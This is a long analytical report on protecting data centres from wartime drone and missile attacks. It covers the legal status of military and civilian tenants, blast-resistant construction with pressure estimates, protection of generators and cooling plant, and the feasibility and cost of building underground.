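Much of this disagreement is about facts. The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, and armed forces like to keep computing close to the fighting because it reduces delay. But US rules generally require cloud contractors to keep Pentagon data inside the United States or on military premises unless an official authorises otherwise, so a commercial building in the Gulf is less likely to hold sensitive American data. On the public evidence, the strikes look unlawful. Nobody has shown that the sites did military work, and Iran said it wanted to find out whether they did, which suggests that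 it did not know. Proof of military use would undercut Boulanin's conclusion but not necessarily that of Moffet and Travers.

### Separate buildings for military work

Article 58 also places duties on the defending side, which must, as far as feasible, move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. These duties bind states, so they would affect a cloud company mainly through government contracts and planning decisions. Moffet and Travers believe states must physically separate civilian data centres from military ones, just as they must not put a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty goes that far.

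Klonowska and Schmitt, writing in Just Security, describe several levels of separation between military and civilian computing. A state can keep military work out of shared data centres. South Korea built a dedicated defence centre, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. A state that needs commercial technology can put it in separate units, such as the self-contained modular data centres that Amazon offers the Pentagon. If sharing is unavoidable, the state can at least keep military work away from buildings that hold health or banking data.

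The majority view treats a building as one object, so a locked room for the military customer does little for the legal status of the other tenants, and the customer needs a separate building. Schmitt considers a power plant that feeds a command post to be contributing to military action even if nearly all its output goes to civilians. By the same logic, a generator yard that serves both a military and a civilian building could become a target. Full separation therefore requires separate power and cooling, and enough space between the buildings that a fire in one does not reach the other. The operator also has to stop its software from moving military jobs into the civilian building when the military one fails.

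Large companies can evidently afford some of this, since Microsoft and Amazon already run cloud regions exclusively for the Pentagon. A small provider with a single building might have to turn down military customers instead. Even for large firms, separation is not always practical. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers who advise technology companies, notes that when a government buys an ordinary commercial service, separating its work from other customers' may be impossible except at the level of the end user.

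### Disclosing or hiding the tenants

Hickey and colleagues advise companies to tell potential adversaries, where possible, that a facility is civilian and what harm an attack on it would cause. This would make the harm easier to foresee, so an attacker would find it more difficult to leave out of the proportionality assessment. They also suggest labelling military workloads so that the company itself can distinguish them from civilian ones.

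If a company declares most of its buildings civilian, an adversary can guess what the others do. The company must also keep the declaration accurate as customers and workloads move, and outsiders cannot easily check it. Companies differ in how much they disclose even about dedicated military sites. Microsoft has disclosed the general locations of its Pentagon-only regions, but Amazon has not.

A reasonable compromise would be for a company to disclose which buildings have no military tenants and say nothing about individual customers. This only works if the company has already separated military from civilian work, because announcing that a building is civilian achieves little if the company cannot say what runs there.

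Hardening a building can also make it look like a military site. The Just Security Q&A describes a civilian building that becomes a military objective through its purpose, because someone is fitting it with military communications and hardening it against attack. Hardening alone would not make a building a military objective, but an operator that thickens its walls to protect customers such as banks and hospitals has good reason to say so publicly.

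### Distance from bases

The planned UAE-US AI Campus, whose first phase is Stargate UAE, is near Al Dhafra Air Base on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. The campus's location was not publicly known until two people confirmed it to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). But in April Iran's armed forces had released a video with a map that purported to show the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Secrecy is unlikely to protect a construction project of that size for long.

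A civilian data centre near a base is in danger mainly because a weapon aimed at the base can miss, and debris from an interception can fall on neighbouring sites. The drone that damaged Amazon's Bahrain facility in March without hitting it directly may have been heading for another target. Being near a base does not by itself make a civilian data centre a military objective.

Proximity to a base can also lend credibility to an attacker's claim that a data centre serves the military. Armed forces want computing nearby, so an adversary may suspect that a large AI campus beside an air base serves it, whoever its real customers are. Reuters reported no evidence that the campus would serve the base. If it did, the buildings used for that work could become military objectives. Moffet and Travers think a data centre inside a secure military area may qualify as a military objective because of its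 location.

A military base's air defences may also cover a data centre nearby. But those defences exist to protect the base, and a commander short of interceptors would probably protect aircraft and troops first.

None of the published guidance sets a safe distance from a base in wartime, and Uptime Institute's warning about runways concerns accidents. Operators therefore have to work out a distance for each site from the design-basis threat, including misses and falling debris, and weigh it against the need for power and fibre. Doing this before construction is much cheaper than doing it after. UAE officials are considering spreading later phases of the campus across the country and putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains.

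### Attackers who want economic damage

Separation and distance do little against an attacker whose aim is economic. Two of the motives that RUSI infers, imposing costs and disrupting daily life, do not depend on who rents the servers, and a purely civilian data centre may suit them better. Such an attack is illegal, and clear evidence of civilian use could help in a later prosecution or compensation claim, but it would not keep the servers running. James Shires of the think tank Virtual Routes told Desmarais that new agreements banning attacks on data centres were unlikely to work against opponents who are openly willing to hit critical infrastructure.

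The UAE campus would have attracted attention wherever it stood, because G42, the Emirati firm leading the project, and two of its partners, Nvidia and Oracle, were on the Guard's list of 18. Moving the campus away from Al Dhafra would reduce the risk from stray weapons and falling debris, but not the risk of being targeted because of who owns it.

Separating military from commercial computing also concentrates the risk on the military site. Kalpouzos considers a data centre used solely or mainly for military work to be targetable, and such a site is easier to identify than a few racks in a commercial hall. A government that uses a dedicated building therefore needs to protect it to a higher standard, though the area to harden will usually be much smaller than a commercial campus.

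## Blast-resistant walls, roofs and outdoor equipment

Careful choices of tenant and site may make an attack less likely, but to reduce the damage from a drone strike, an operator has to change the building and the equipment around it. Engineers have designed buildings to withstand explosions for decades, mostly to protect people from vehicle bombs or to contain accidents in ammunition stores. They can use the same calculations for a data centre, but often have to change their assumptions about where the explosion happens.

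### What an explosion does

A detonation turns explosive into hot gas in a fraction of a millisecond, and the gas drives the surrounding air outwards as a shock wave. As the wave passes, the pressure jumps almost instantly, falls over several milliseconds and then dips briefly below normal. The size of the jump is the peak pressure. The wave exerts what is called the incident pressure on a surface it sweeps across, such as a flat roof when a bomb explodes in the street. A wall facing the explosion stops the moving air, and the resulting reflected pressure is at least twice as high.

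The damage also depends on how long the pressure lasts. Impulse, the pressure added up over the time it acts, determines how much speed the wave gives a wall. A window is light and brittle, so the peak pressure usually breaks it. A thick concrete wall has hardly moved by the time the wave has passed, so its survival depends more on the impulse.

Explosions throw fragments as well. Primary fragments come from the weapon, and secondary fragments are nearby objects that the blast picks up. Either kind can cut a cable or puncture a cooling pipe in a building whose walls survive. The fireball, the drone's fuel, or diesel and electrical equipment damaged by the explosion can also start a fire.

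### Pressure at 10 and 30 metres

Engineers express the size of a charge as the weight of TNT that would produce the same blast. They then combine weight and distance into one number, the scaled distance:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

R is the distance from the charge to the structure in metres, and W is the charge in kilograms of TNT. Two explosions with the same Z produce about the same peak pressure. *MIL-HDBK-1013/14*, a US military design handbook, bases this relationship on testing. The formula uses a cube root because the energy spreads through a volume, which grows with the cube of the distance. A charge eight times as heavy therefore produces about the same peak pressure at twice the distance.

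The cube root of 100 is 4.64, so for 100 kg of TNT, Z is about 2.2 at 10 metres and 6.5 at 30 metres. The other values in this table come from curves for a charge at ground level in the open, which Charles Kingery and Gerald Bulmash published for the US Army in 1984.

| 100 kg of TNT | At 10 m | At 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled distance (m/kg^(1/3)) | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| Peak incident pressure | 240 kPa | 28 kPa |
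| Peak reflected pressure | 850 kPa | 63 kPa |
| Reflected impulse | 1,540 kPa·ms | 440 kPa·ms |
| Length of an equivalent triangular pulse | 4 ms | 14 ms |

Tripling the distance cuts the reflected pressure to about a thirteenth, but the impulse only to between a quarter and a third. Extra standoff therefore helps windows more than it helps heavy walls. Even at 30 metres, the load is severe for an ordinary building. For comparison, a strong gale exerts roughly 1 kPa on a wall.

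Blast-resistant walls are heavy because a given impulse moves a heavier wall more slowly. A concrete wall 30 centimetres thick weighs about 720 kg per square metre. If nothing held it in place, the explosion at 10 metres would set it moving at about two metres a second, and well-designed reinforcement may be able to stop it. Metal cladding at 25 kg per square metre would reach about 60 metres a second and endanger everything behind it.

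### The engineer's steps

Designers begin with the design-basis threat, which is the attack a building is designed to resist. UFC 4-010-01, the US Department of Defense's minimum antiterrorism standards for buildings, explains that a team of intelligence, security and engineering staff sets this threat for each military facility, based on the likelihood of the threat and the value of what is inside (DoD, 2018). A cloud company has engineers but usually no access to military intelligence, so it would need a government to tell it which weapons to plan for.

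A design can also become outdated during the building's life. The Ukrainian news site 112.ua quotes Serhii Sukhomlyn, head of Ukraine's restoration agency, as saying that Russia's Shahed drones used to carry 40 to 50 kg of explosive and can now carry up to 90 kg. By the cube-root rule, an increase from 50 to 90 kg requires 22% more standoff to keep the peak pressure on a wall the same. Operators can rarely move a fence, so they would have to include some margin in the original design.

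The next step is to calculate the blast load. The main American standard for private buildings is ASCE/SEI 59, from the American Society of Civil Engineers. *Blast Protection of Buildings*, by the standard's committee chair (Dusenberry, 2022), describes the basic procedure. The engineer converts the explosive to an equivalent weight of TNT, finds the pressure and impulse at the given distance, and adjusts them for the angle at which the wave meets each surface. The engineer then replaces the real pressure curve with a triangle that has the same peak and impulse. For an ordinary building, a model of one mass on a spring may be enough to predict how a wall responds, but unusual structures need detailed computer simulation or tests.

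The owner also has to decide how much damage is acceptable. ASCE/SEI 59 offers four levels of protection, from lowest to highest: preventing collapse, saving lives, preserving property and keeping the building continuously occupied. A data-centre owner would presumably want one of the top two, but the computers could still stop running at either level.

Another military manual, DoD's *Structures to Resist the Effects of Accidental Explosions* (2008), or UFC 3-340-02, comes closer because it has a protection category for equipment. A 2014 revision limited the bending of many concrete slabs and beams in that category to six degrees at the supports, so that large pieces of concrete do not break off the inner face. At that limit, a slab spanning six metres and folding in the middle would sag by more than 30 centimetres. It might still protect a stored crate, but a data hall often has cable trays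 and pipes hanging just under the ceiling, so the designer would have to set a tighter limit or hang them from something else.

The last step is detailing, which largely means ensuring the structure bends before it breaks. Concrete cracks at small movements, so steel reinforcement has to stretch and absorb the energy. Bars near both faces let a wall resist the first push and the rebound. Dusenberry describes rules in the revised standard for the same purpose, such as joining reinforcing bars near a slab's supports, where a joint is less likely to fail. Steel connections must either fail gradually or carry 130% of the force that would bend the beam to its limit.

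Openings need the same care, because blast can enter through a weak door even if the wall is strong. Under ASCE/SEI 59, window anchorages must be at least 1.5 times as strong as the frames, unless the designer uses tested energy-absorbing anchors. Large roll-up doors, which data centres use for rack deliveries, need not fully meet the normal door requirements if a catch system stops the debris. Many data halls have no windows, so the main difficulty is protecting the openings for air.

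### Why vehicle-bomb rules fall short

Protection against vehicle bombs relies heavily on standoff, the distance between the explosive and the building. An older edition of the Pentagon's antiterrorism standards, DoD (2003), described keeping explosives as far away as possible as the most cost-effective solution, and set distances at which a building would need little extra strengthening. The 2018 revision removed the fixed threat and matching distances, according to NAVFAC (2024), the US Navy's construction command. But the current edition's advice on site planning still concerns parked vehicles and hand-delivered devices.

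When a drone reaches the roof, R is close to zero and the calculation above is of little use, because the pressure is concentrated on a small area instead of spread evenly across a surface. There it may crush the concrete, knock pieces off the inner face or make a hole before the rest of the slab has time to bend. The roof may also be weaker than the walls. If a bomb explodes in the street 30 metres away, the load on a flat roof is roughly the incident pressure, less than half the load on the front wall, so a designer who considered only that threat could reasonably have made the roof lighter.

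Commercial practice also leaves out other parts of a military attack. Dusenberry notes that the most common blast designs for commercial buildings ignore fragments. The updated standard adds a simplified method for secondary fragments. ASCE's *Blast Protection of Buildings* (2023), the published standard, excludes multiple explosions. Repeated strikes are a realistic threat to a data centre, and a slab that cracked and stretched to absorb the first explosion is less able to withstand the next. The standard also sets no rules against progressive collapse, in which the loss of one column brings down the floors it supported. A companion standard, ASCE 76-23, covers collapse that is out of proportion to the original damage (ASCE, 2023).

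The Pentagon's minimum standards also exist mainly to save people. They generally apply to buildings with at least 11 regular occupants and more than one person per 40 square metres. An average data centre of 9,300 square metres would need over 230 people inside to qualify, and most have far fewer. The Pentagon allows a higher level of protection for buildings that must keep operating, but planners must work out that level separately.

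Some of the minimum standards would still be useful in a data centre, including bracing for overhead equipment and an emergency shutoff for outside air. For protection against military weapons, the Pentagon uses NATO criteria for "semi-hardened", "protected" and "hardened" facilities. It exempts those buildings from the antiterrorism rules because they must withstand much more severe threats. A contractor can therefore meet UFC 4-010-01 without designing a building to survive a missile.

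The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a handbook for building owners and engineers, *Protection against unmanned aircraft systems* (2023), which covers risk assessment and physical hardening. It deals with malicious drone use in general, so an owner worried about a long-range military drone would still need to choose a specific threat to design against and do the calculations.

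### Stronger roofs, outer layers and compartments

Thickening a roof to protect against drones adds a lot of weight. An extra 30 centimetres of concrete on a single-storey building of average size would put about 6,700 tonnes on its frame. Designers can plan the columns and foundations of a new building to carry the load, but adding it to an existing building could mean rebuilding much of the structure while the computers run below. If the roof helps to brace the walls, ASCE/SEI 59 also requires engineers to check it as part of the system that keeps the whole building upright.

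It is cheaper to strengthen only the parts the site cannot operate without. A hardened inner room could hold network equipment or the storage for data that has no other copy, while other racks stay under the ordinary roof. JIATF 401's *Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a guide from a US military task force on small drones, recommends this kind of selective hardening over enclosing a whole site. Some owners are considering putting new buildings underground, where soil or rock provides part of the protection.

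A sacrificial layer is an outer screen, such as a net, a mesh or a light second roof, that makes a weapon explode before it reaches the main structure. SlashGear's *Camo, Nets & More* traces the idea to military protection against mortars. The gap between the layers adds a little standoff, but 50 kg of TNT exploding five metres from a roof has a scaled distance of only 1.4, a harsher load than any in the table above. The screen also lets most of the blast and many fragments through, so it needs a strong structure behind it.

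Internal compartments are meant to limit the damage if a weapon gets inside the building. Strong walls divide the building into sections, and the designer puts each complete set of power and cooling equipment in a different section. This gives a 2N design some protection against a common-cause failure of both sets. DoD wrote UFC 3-340-02 partly to stop an explosion from spreading between parts of a structure, so the engineering is well established for ammunition plants.

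A small, tightly sealed room, however, suffers more from an explosion inside it. Hot gas fills the room and keeps pushing on the walls after the shock has passed, and its pressure is higher when the room has less free volume and smaller openings for the gas to escape through. Designers can add panels that give way outwards, provided that the released gas does not hit something important, such as a generator.

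### What Ukraine learned from its substations

The best wartime evidence for concrete protection comes from Ukraine's electricity grid. Ukrainian engineers surrounded equipment with sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with stones) as a first level of protection, mainly against fragments. For the second level, they built reinforced concrete structures around large transformers to withstand attack drones.

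By 15 October 2025, 74 facilities with this second level of protection had lost one autotransformer, which was destroyed by a heavy rocket. Oleksandr Kharchenko, director of the Energy Industry Research Center in Kyiv, gave these figures in Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025). He also described a facility that kept working even though its defences took 13 hits in one attack.

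The 98% figure is the share of protected facilities that had not lost an autotransformer. It includes any facilities Russia never attacked, so it may overstate how well the protection works. The International Energy Agency (IEA) also credits the combination of air defence and passive protection with repelling some attacks, which makes it hard to say how much the concrete achieved alone.

Reports of individual attacks are more informative, though they do not quite agree. Energy minister Denys Shmyhal told parliament that concrete structures had survived up to 20 drone hits in some cases, according to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*. Sukhomlyn said Russia launched up to 20 Shaheds a day at one substation, and an average of five or six reached it. If both men meant the same substation, the lower figure for hits is more likely to be right.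 By Sukhomlyn's account, the outer screen worked as a sacrificial layer should, taking damage while the concrete behind it stayed intact and kept debris off the transformers.

There is decent evidence that concrete with an outer screen can protect a transformer from drones, but in at least one case it failed against a heavier weapon. RUSI's *Fighting for the Light* claims only that hardening slows the damage, because attackers need more munitions and more sophisticated ones.

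Applying this to data centres requires an inference. A transformer is compact and rugged, and engineers can build a box around it. A data hall is far larger, needs a long roof, and holds electronics that dust or a burst pipe can stop. So far, most of the experience from data centres themselves comes from damaged buildings whose owners have not said what protection, if any, the buildings had.

Operators are adopting some of these measures anyway. In early September, about a month before the strikes on Yandex, the head of the Russian hosting company RUVDS said that some data centres had begun strengthening the defences around their outdoor engineering equipment (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*). In the UAE, one person familiar with the revised plan for the AI campus told Reuters that it would probably include blast-resistant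 concrete and extra backup power and cooling (The Straits Times).

### Generators, transformers and cooling plant

The Ukrainian shelter designs are better suited to a data centre's outdoor machinery, especially its transformers. Generators can also go in concrete enclosures, but they need air for the engine and radiator, a path for the exhaust, and doors wide enough to replace the machine. Offset walls in front of the openings can let air flow around them while stopping fragments that fly straight.

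Cooling plant is harder to enclose because it has to remove nearly all the heat the site produces. Removing one megawatt of heat takes more than 80 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 10°C. At a moderate air speed of three metres a second, a 50 MW site would need around 1,400 square metres of openings. Most of this equipment therefore cannot go in a closed concrete box. Designers can put walls between and around the units, leave the top open or cover it with mesh, and move the pumps and controls, which need much less air, into a hardened room.

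Spacing outdoor equipment apart is the simplest protection against blast if there is enough land. Fragments can travel much further than damaging blast pressure, so separated units still benefit from a wall between them. Anchoring loose or bulky objects in the yard also reduces the debris a blast can throw.

An operator with spare units need not shelter every machine. Ukrenergo, Ukraine's state grid operator, has 160 to 180 large transformers, which can carry two or three times what the country consumes. Its former head Volodymyr Kudrytsky said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrenergo secures over one-third of transformers with concrete shelters, ensuring sufficient capacity* (2025) that the more than 70 transformers under shelters could meet all or nearly all consumption. A data centre with a 2N design could likewise shelter one of its two sets of generators. An N+1 site has only one spare generator,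 so it would have to shelter all but one.

If only some of the equipment is sheltered, it has to include everything the site needs to keep running. Protected generators cannot do that if an attack destroys their exposed fuel pumps or switchgear, or all the chillers. Spare parts also need to be stored off site, because replacing a large transformer can take months.

Adding shelters to a working site disrupts operations. Ukrenergo had to switch off substation equipment while the protection was built, and temporarily cut off some consumers, according to Ukrainian News' *Over 50% of energy facilities have anti-drone protection installed*. A data centre with spare units could switch off and shelter one unit at a time, but it would have less backup during the work. That is a good reason to build shelters before a war, when the grid is reliable.

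### Nets and barriers

Nets are lighter than concrete and quicker to install. JIATF 401 recommends netting or tensioned cables over power equipment, and screens to hide important machinery. A photograph in its guide shows temporary tenting over a data centre's backup generators. These measures can work against someone flying a small commercial drone by camera from a mile or two away. They offer much less protection against a long-range drone that flies to preprogrammed coordinates, since it does not need to see the generators.

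Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company, considered heavier barriers for its refineries and depots. Hackers obtained the company's presentation on the subject, according to Euromaidan Press' *Rosneft’s classified document recommended smoke screens against GPS-guided drones* (2026). In it, Rosneft's engineers describe eight designs using materials such as steel cable, scaffolding, shipping containers and concrete panels, and list the drawbacks of each.

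The engineers conceded that cable nets around storage tanks do not resist fragments. Scaffolding was expensive and too scarce to protect all the company's facilities. Container walls would require thousands of containers for each refinery and had not been tested at industrial scale. Defence24's *How the Russians protect refineries against drones?* adds that scaffolding caused problems with snow loads and firefighting. The presentation's overall conclusion was that physical measures "do not guarantee the safety of protected facilities". At an oil depot in Velikiye Luki, in western Russia, netting failed to stop a Ukrainian strike in February 2026.

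Nets can still help. The Ukrainian substation had a net too, with concrete behind it, and the equipment survived. A refinery also has large fuel tanks that a few fragments can set alight, whereas most of a data centre is less flammable. But a net over a yard of unprotected chillers would probably leave them exposed to fragments even if it stopped the drone. The operator would also have to leave room for cranes, fire engines and the flow of hot air. One of Rosneft's sounder ideas was to replace the light walls of pumping stations with reinforced concrete panels, and a data centre operator could do the same for its pump rooms.

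### Containing fire, smoke and water

A fire compartment is a room or group of rooms whose walls, floors and doors hold back a fire for a set time, often an hour or two. Builders seal the gaps around cables and pipes that pass between compartments, and dampers close the air ducts. If the compartment contains the fire, crews have a smaller area to spray and the other halls may stay dry.

An explosion can crack fire-resistant walls, bend doors and let fire-suppression gas escape. Fire-resistant walls near a likely point of impact therefore need blast resistance too, and a site that relies on gas needs a second way to suppress fire.

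Water is the usual alternative, ideally used only where something is burning. In a typical sprinkler system, each head opens separately when it gets hot. A pre-action system also keeps water out of the pipes until detectors confirm a fire, so if the blast breaks a pipe in another room, that room is less likely to flood. Valves for each compartment let staff shut off a damaged section. Water mist uses fine droplets and much less water, but open walls and moving air can make it less effective.

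Some water will probably still get in, especially from fire hoses. CRN reported roughly an inch of water at Amazon's UAE site. Over a hall of 1,000 square metres, an inch of water weighs about 25 tonnes, which a single hose delivering 500 litres a minute could supply in 50 minutes. Floor drains, raised sills at the doors and waterproofing in the floor above can keep the water from spreading. Electrical connections also need to be well above floor level.

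If firefighters can cut the power to one compartment and confirm that it is off, they have less reason to shut down the rest of the site. This requires separate switches in a safe place, clear labels and an agreement with the local fire service before any emergency. After a strike, firefighters may still cut all the power if they cannot tell which cables are damaged.

Batteries and diesel are best kept in separate compartments. Lithium-ion batteries can reignite after a fire appears to be out and may need cooling with water for hours, so battery rooms are better located away from data halls. Low walls around fuel tanks keep leaked fuel from running under the generators or into the building.

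Soot can reach further than flames if the cooling system draws it in. The Pentagon's antiterrorism standards require an emergency air shutoff as a defence against airborne contamination, and one would also make sense in a data centre that cools its halls with outside air. But once the dampers close, the halls will overheat within minutes unless the site has a second way to cool them or staff reduce the computing load.

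## Building underground and inside mountains

Soil and rock can serve as a very thick roof. In late October 2026, after the strikes on Yandex and Sberbank, Russia's digital ministry recommended that strategic data centres still under construction go underground or into bunkers, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). A site is strategic if damage to it would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. The ministry also wants the protective structures to keep the server halls, cooling and power running. Cooling and power are harder to keep running because both depend on connections to the surface.

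### How the cover works

When a weapon explodes on the ground, much of its energy goes into the air. The rest travels down as a shock, which weakens as it spreads out and as the soil grains rub against each other. The soil cover also stops fragments and keeps fire away from the roof. Three metres of soil weighs about 5.4 tonnes per square metre, more than seven times as much as a 30-centimetre concrete slab, so a given impulse moves it far less.

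A weapon can bury itself in soft soil before exploding. The packed earth then confines the explosion and drives more of its energy into the ground. Military designers often add a concrete slab near the top of the soil to set the weapon off early, with more soil underneath to spread the shock. Good drainage also helps, because waterlogged soil transmits shock better than dry sand.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Heating, Ventilating, and Air Conditioning of Hardened Installations* (2003), since withdrawn by the Pentagon, distinguishes shallow from deep burial. A shallow structure cannot absorb an explosion directly overhead, while a deep one has so much cover that its designers worry mainly about the shaking of the ground, or ground shock. The Corps considered deep installations almost invulnerable, but also the most expensive and the hardest to operate. Racks and pipes in deep installations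 still need flexible mountings, because ground shock can break equipment even when the hall stays intact.

### Trenches, old mines and new caverns

The simplest method is cut-and-cover. Builders dig a pit, construct a concrete box in it and cover it with soil. They can do this on most sites and choose the layout freely, but the roof has to carry the soil permanently. Three metres of soil over an average data centre of 9,300 square metres weighs about 50,000 tonnes. It is cheaper to build at ground level and heap soil over the building, though the Corps counts a structure as above ground if the slopes are steeper than one in four.

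Converting a mine or bunker avoids most of the digging. In a sound mine the rock supports itself, so the building inside can be light. Jeff Springborn of LightEdge, which runs data centres in American mines, said his company could put up a shell in about 90 days. He estimated that a building above ground strong enough for severe tornadoes costs around $600 per square foot ($6,500 per square metre). In Fierce Network's *Data centers are ugly why not bury them all*, he and Greg Cantrell of Bluebird, another mine operator, said the main limitation is that few suitable mines are close enough to power and fibre. Old bunkers are often harder to convert than mines because their thick internal walls are difficult to move, but those walls can provide ready-made compartments. ServerNews reports that the hosting company RuVDS has a data centre in a former Soviet military bunker near Moscow, where heavy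 sealed doors separate the sections.

Engineers can choose the depth and shape of a new cavern if they find good rock, but they also have to dispose of what they remove. Excavating a hall of 9,300 square metres with an eight-metre ceiling produces about 200,000 tonnes of rock, not counting the access tunnels. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country is considering mountain sites, but most existing underground data centres reuse space dug for another purpose.

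### Removing 115 megawatts of heat

A hall whose computers draw 100 MW needs more electricity to run pumps and fans and to cover electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness is the site's total electricity use divided by the computers' share. Lefdal Mine, a data centre in Norway, guarantees a ratio of 1.15, according to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025). At that ratio, the hall would draw 115 MW and have to get rid of about 115 MW of heat for as long as the computers run.

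| Where the heat goes | What 115 MW requires |
|---|---|
| Surrounding granite, 20°C cooler than the hall | More than 20 square kilometres of rock surface after the first year |
| Outside air, warmed by 10°C | About 9,500 cubic metres a second |
| River or sea water, warmed by 10°C | About 2.7 cubic metres a second |
| Evaporation in cooling towers | Roughly 170 tonnes of water an hour |
| Stored water, warmed from 10°C to 40°C | About 3,300 cubic metres for every hour of operation |

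The surrounding rock contributes negligible cooling to a 100 MW underground data centre, because rock conducts heat slowly and the layer nearest the hall absorbs less as it warms. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* mentions lower underground temperatures as a way to save on cooling equipment, which may be true of a small, lightly loaded room.

Cooling with outside air alone would take about a dozen intake shafts, each ten metres across, and another dozen for exhaust, even with the air moving at ten metres a second. The Corps likewise found that cooling a hardened structure with outside air quickly becomes impractical. Its designers recirculate and chill the inside air, and bring in only as much outside air as the occupants and a few other systems need.

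Water carries more than 3,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air. One pipe about 1.2 metres in diameter could bring in enough water to cool the whole hall, and a second could carry it out, so the rock needs only small openings. Unless there is a cold sea, lake or river nearby to take the heat, the site also needs cooling towers or large banks of fans in the open.

### What remains at the surface

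A buried data centre still needs cooling equipment, power lines, fibre, entrances, and air intakes and exhausts for its generators. Losing all the cooling would stop the computers, so burial shifts some of the vulnerability from the halls to the surface connections.

This is still an improvement. The connections are smaller than a data hall's roof, and an operator can install duplicates far apart. Replacing a pump or a fan is also easier than recovering lost data. If the halls survive, a successful strike is more likely to cause an outage than the permanent losses that customers of Amazon and Yandex suffered.

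Operators can also move more equipment underground. When Lefdal expanded its power supply, it put the new transformers in separate halls deep in the mountain, partly to protect them from drones, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. The power cables reach them through separate entry points and drilled passages, which reduces the chance that one event will cut them all.

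Military installations also prepare to operate sealed. They normally use cooling towers or radiators, but when an attack is imminent they close the outside openings and send their heat into a protected reservoir, since rivers and ponds are exposed to attack. *Waste Heat Disposal*, a chapter of the Corps' manual, describes reservoirs built as long tunnels, which are economical to dig. For the 100 MW hall, a day's supply of cold water would fill a tunnel ten metres wide, ten metres high and nearly 800 metres long.

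The generators make this harder. A diesel engine turns about 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, so supplying 115 MW would release roughly another 170 MW of heat, some of it through the exhaust. The engines would also need well over 100 cubic metres of air a second, so the site could not close completely. The Corps gives engines their own reservoir because they tolerate hotter water than refrigeration plant does. It also suggests using the diesel tanks to absorb heat, although diesel absorbs less than half as much heat per litre as water and gives off dangerous vapour if it gets too warm.

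Running a large data centre at full load while sealed is therefore unrealistic. If staff could shut down 90% of the computing and keep only essential services, the same tunnel of water would last about ten days. A vault for backup copies is easier still to keep sealed, because staff can switch off most of its machines until it reopens.

### Pionen, Lefdal and Jerusalem

Pionen belongs to the Swedish internet company Bahnhof. According to Cisco Press, it is a former nuclear bunker 30 metres under Stockholm that opened as a data centre in 2008, with two submarine diesel engines for standby power. It is famous for its waterfalls and greenhouses, but it is small. Data Center Map's *Bahnhof* lists a capacity of 0.8 MW and 500 square metres of server space. Its waste heat goes into the city's district heating system (All Things Nordic, *Beneath Stockholm*, 2026). Helsinki has a similar site in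 an old bomb shelter beneath its cathedral, where Baltic water cools 2 MW of servers and the recovered heat warms about 500 homes.

Lefdal, a much larger site, occupies a former mine in western Norway, 700 metres inside a mountain and 60 metres below sea level. The company uses 80 MW of capacity and has planned further phases of 120 and 200 MW. Cold water from a fjord flows through heat exchangers, where it cools a separate freshwater circuit that serves the halls. The main level has 12 exchangers of 7.5 MW each, one more than it needs to handle 80 MW. This N+1 arrangement is common above ground.

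Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle opens Israeli cloud region in Jerusalem* describes Oracle's site as a bunker of 14,000 square metres on four floors, 50 metres down, beneath five levels of parking and a 17-storey office tower. At Pionen's ratio of power to floor area, its capacity would be about 10 MW, though newer equipment could raise that considerably. Lefdal's cooling method would not work there because Jerusalem has no sea or large river to absorb the heat. Oracle's Israel manager, describing the company's own product, told Scheer (2021) that a missile could hit the facility directly and "the services will keep running", but did not specify the size of the missile.

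A gigawatt AI campus would need about 12 times Lefdal's present capacity, or 1,250 times Pionen's. Lefdal would reach only 400 MW after both planned phases, while the UAE campus is supposed to grow to 5 gigawatts, according to Combs in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*. Existing sites show that operators can run tens of megawatts underground when they have a mine to build in and a fjord for cooling. They are weak evidence that anyone could bury a whole AI campus, particularly in a desert, where the air is hot and water is scarce.

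### The price of burial

The most widely quoted estimate is that a new nuclear-hardened underground data centre in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot ($21,500 per square metre), twice as much as building above ground. It comes from Larry Hall, who owns the Kansas bunker company Survival Condo, and appears in the Semafor article *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026). A shelter the size of an average data centre might cost $200 million, before energy, cooling and servers.

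Hall sells bunkers, and the builders who spoke to Semafor for its earlier article cited no completed data-centre projects. His company designs for an extreme threat. Its bunkers are modelled on Cold War missile silos, with concrete walls nine feet (2.7 metres) thick, and sit 200 feet (60 metres) underground. An operator worried only about drones could choose a much lighter structure. Hall's lowest quotation, $45 million for an existing bunker, is a poor guide to data-centre prices because the plan had 11 floors of living quarters and only four for computing.

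Other estimates are lower:

| Source of the estimate | Type of site | Cost compared with building above ground |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, bunker builder | New nuclear-hardened bunker | About double |
| Denis Patrikeev, iKS-Consulting | New underground data centre in Russia | 30–40% more |
| Amberg Engineering, tunnel designers | Unnamed client's project | Comparable |
| UBS, which arranged a loan to Lefdal | Existing mine | 30–50% less per megawatt |
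| Lefdal | Existing mine | 50–60% less |

Patrikeev's estimate, reported by ServerNews, is probably the most useful for a new site. It compares facilities of similar capacity and reliability, and he attributes the extra cost to excavation, waterproofing and ventilation. Amberg's comparison appears in Smith (2023), in *Data centres*, where the firm's Antonia Cornaro adds that the cooling system would need "a complete rethink". Amberg designs caverns, so it has an interest in the answer. So do Lefdal, whose figure comes from Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month*, and UBS. Their savings also depend on a mining company having already paid for the excavation.

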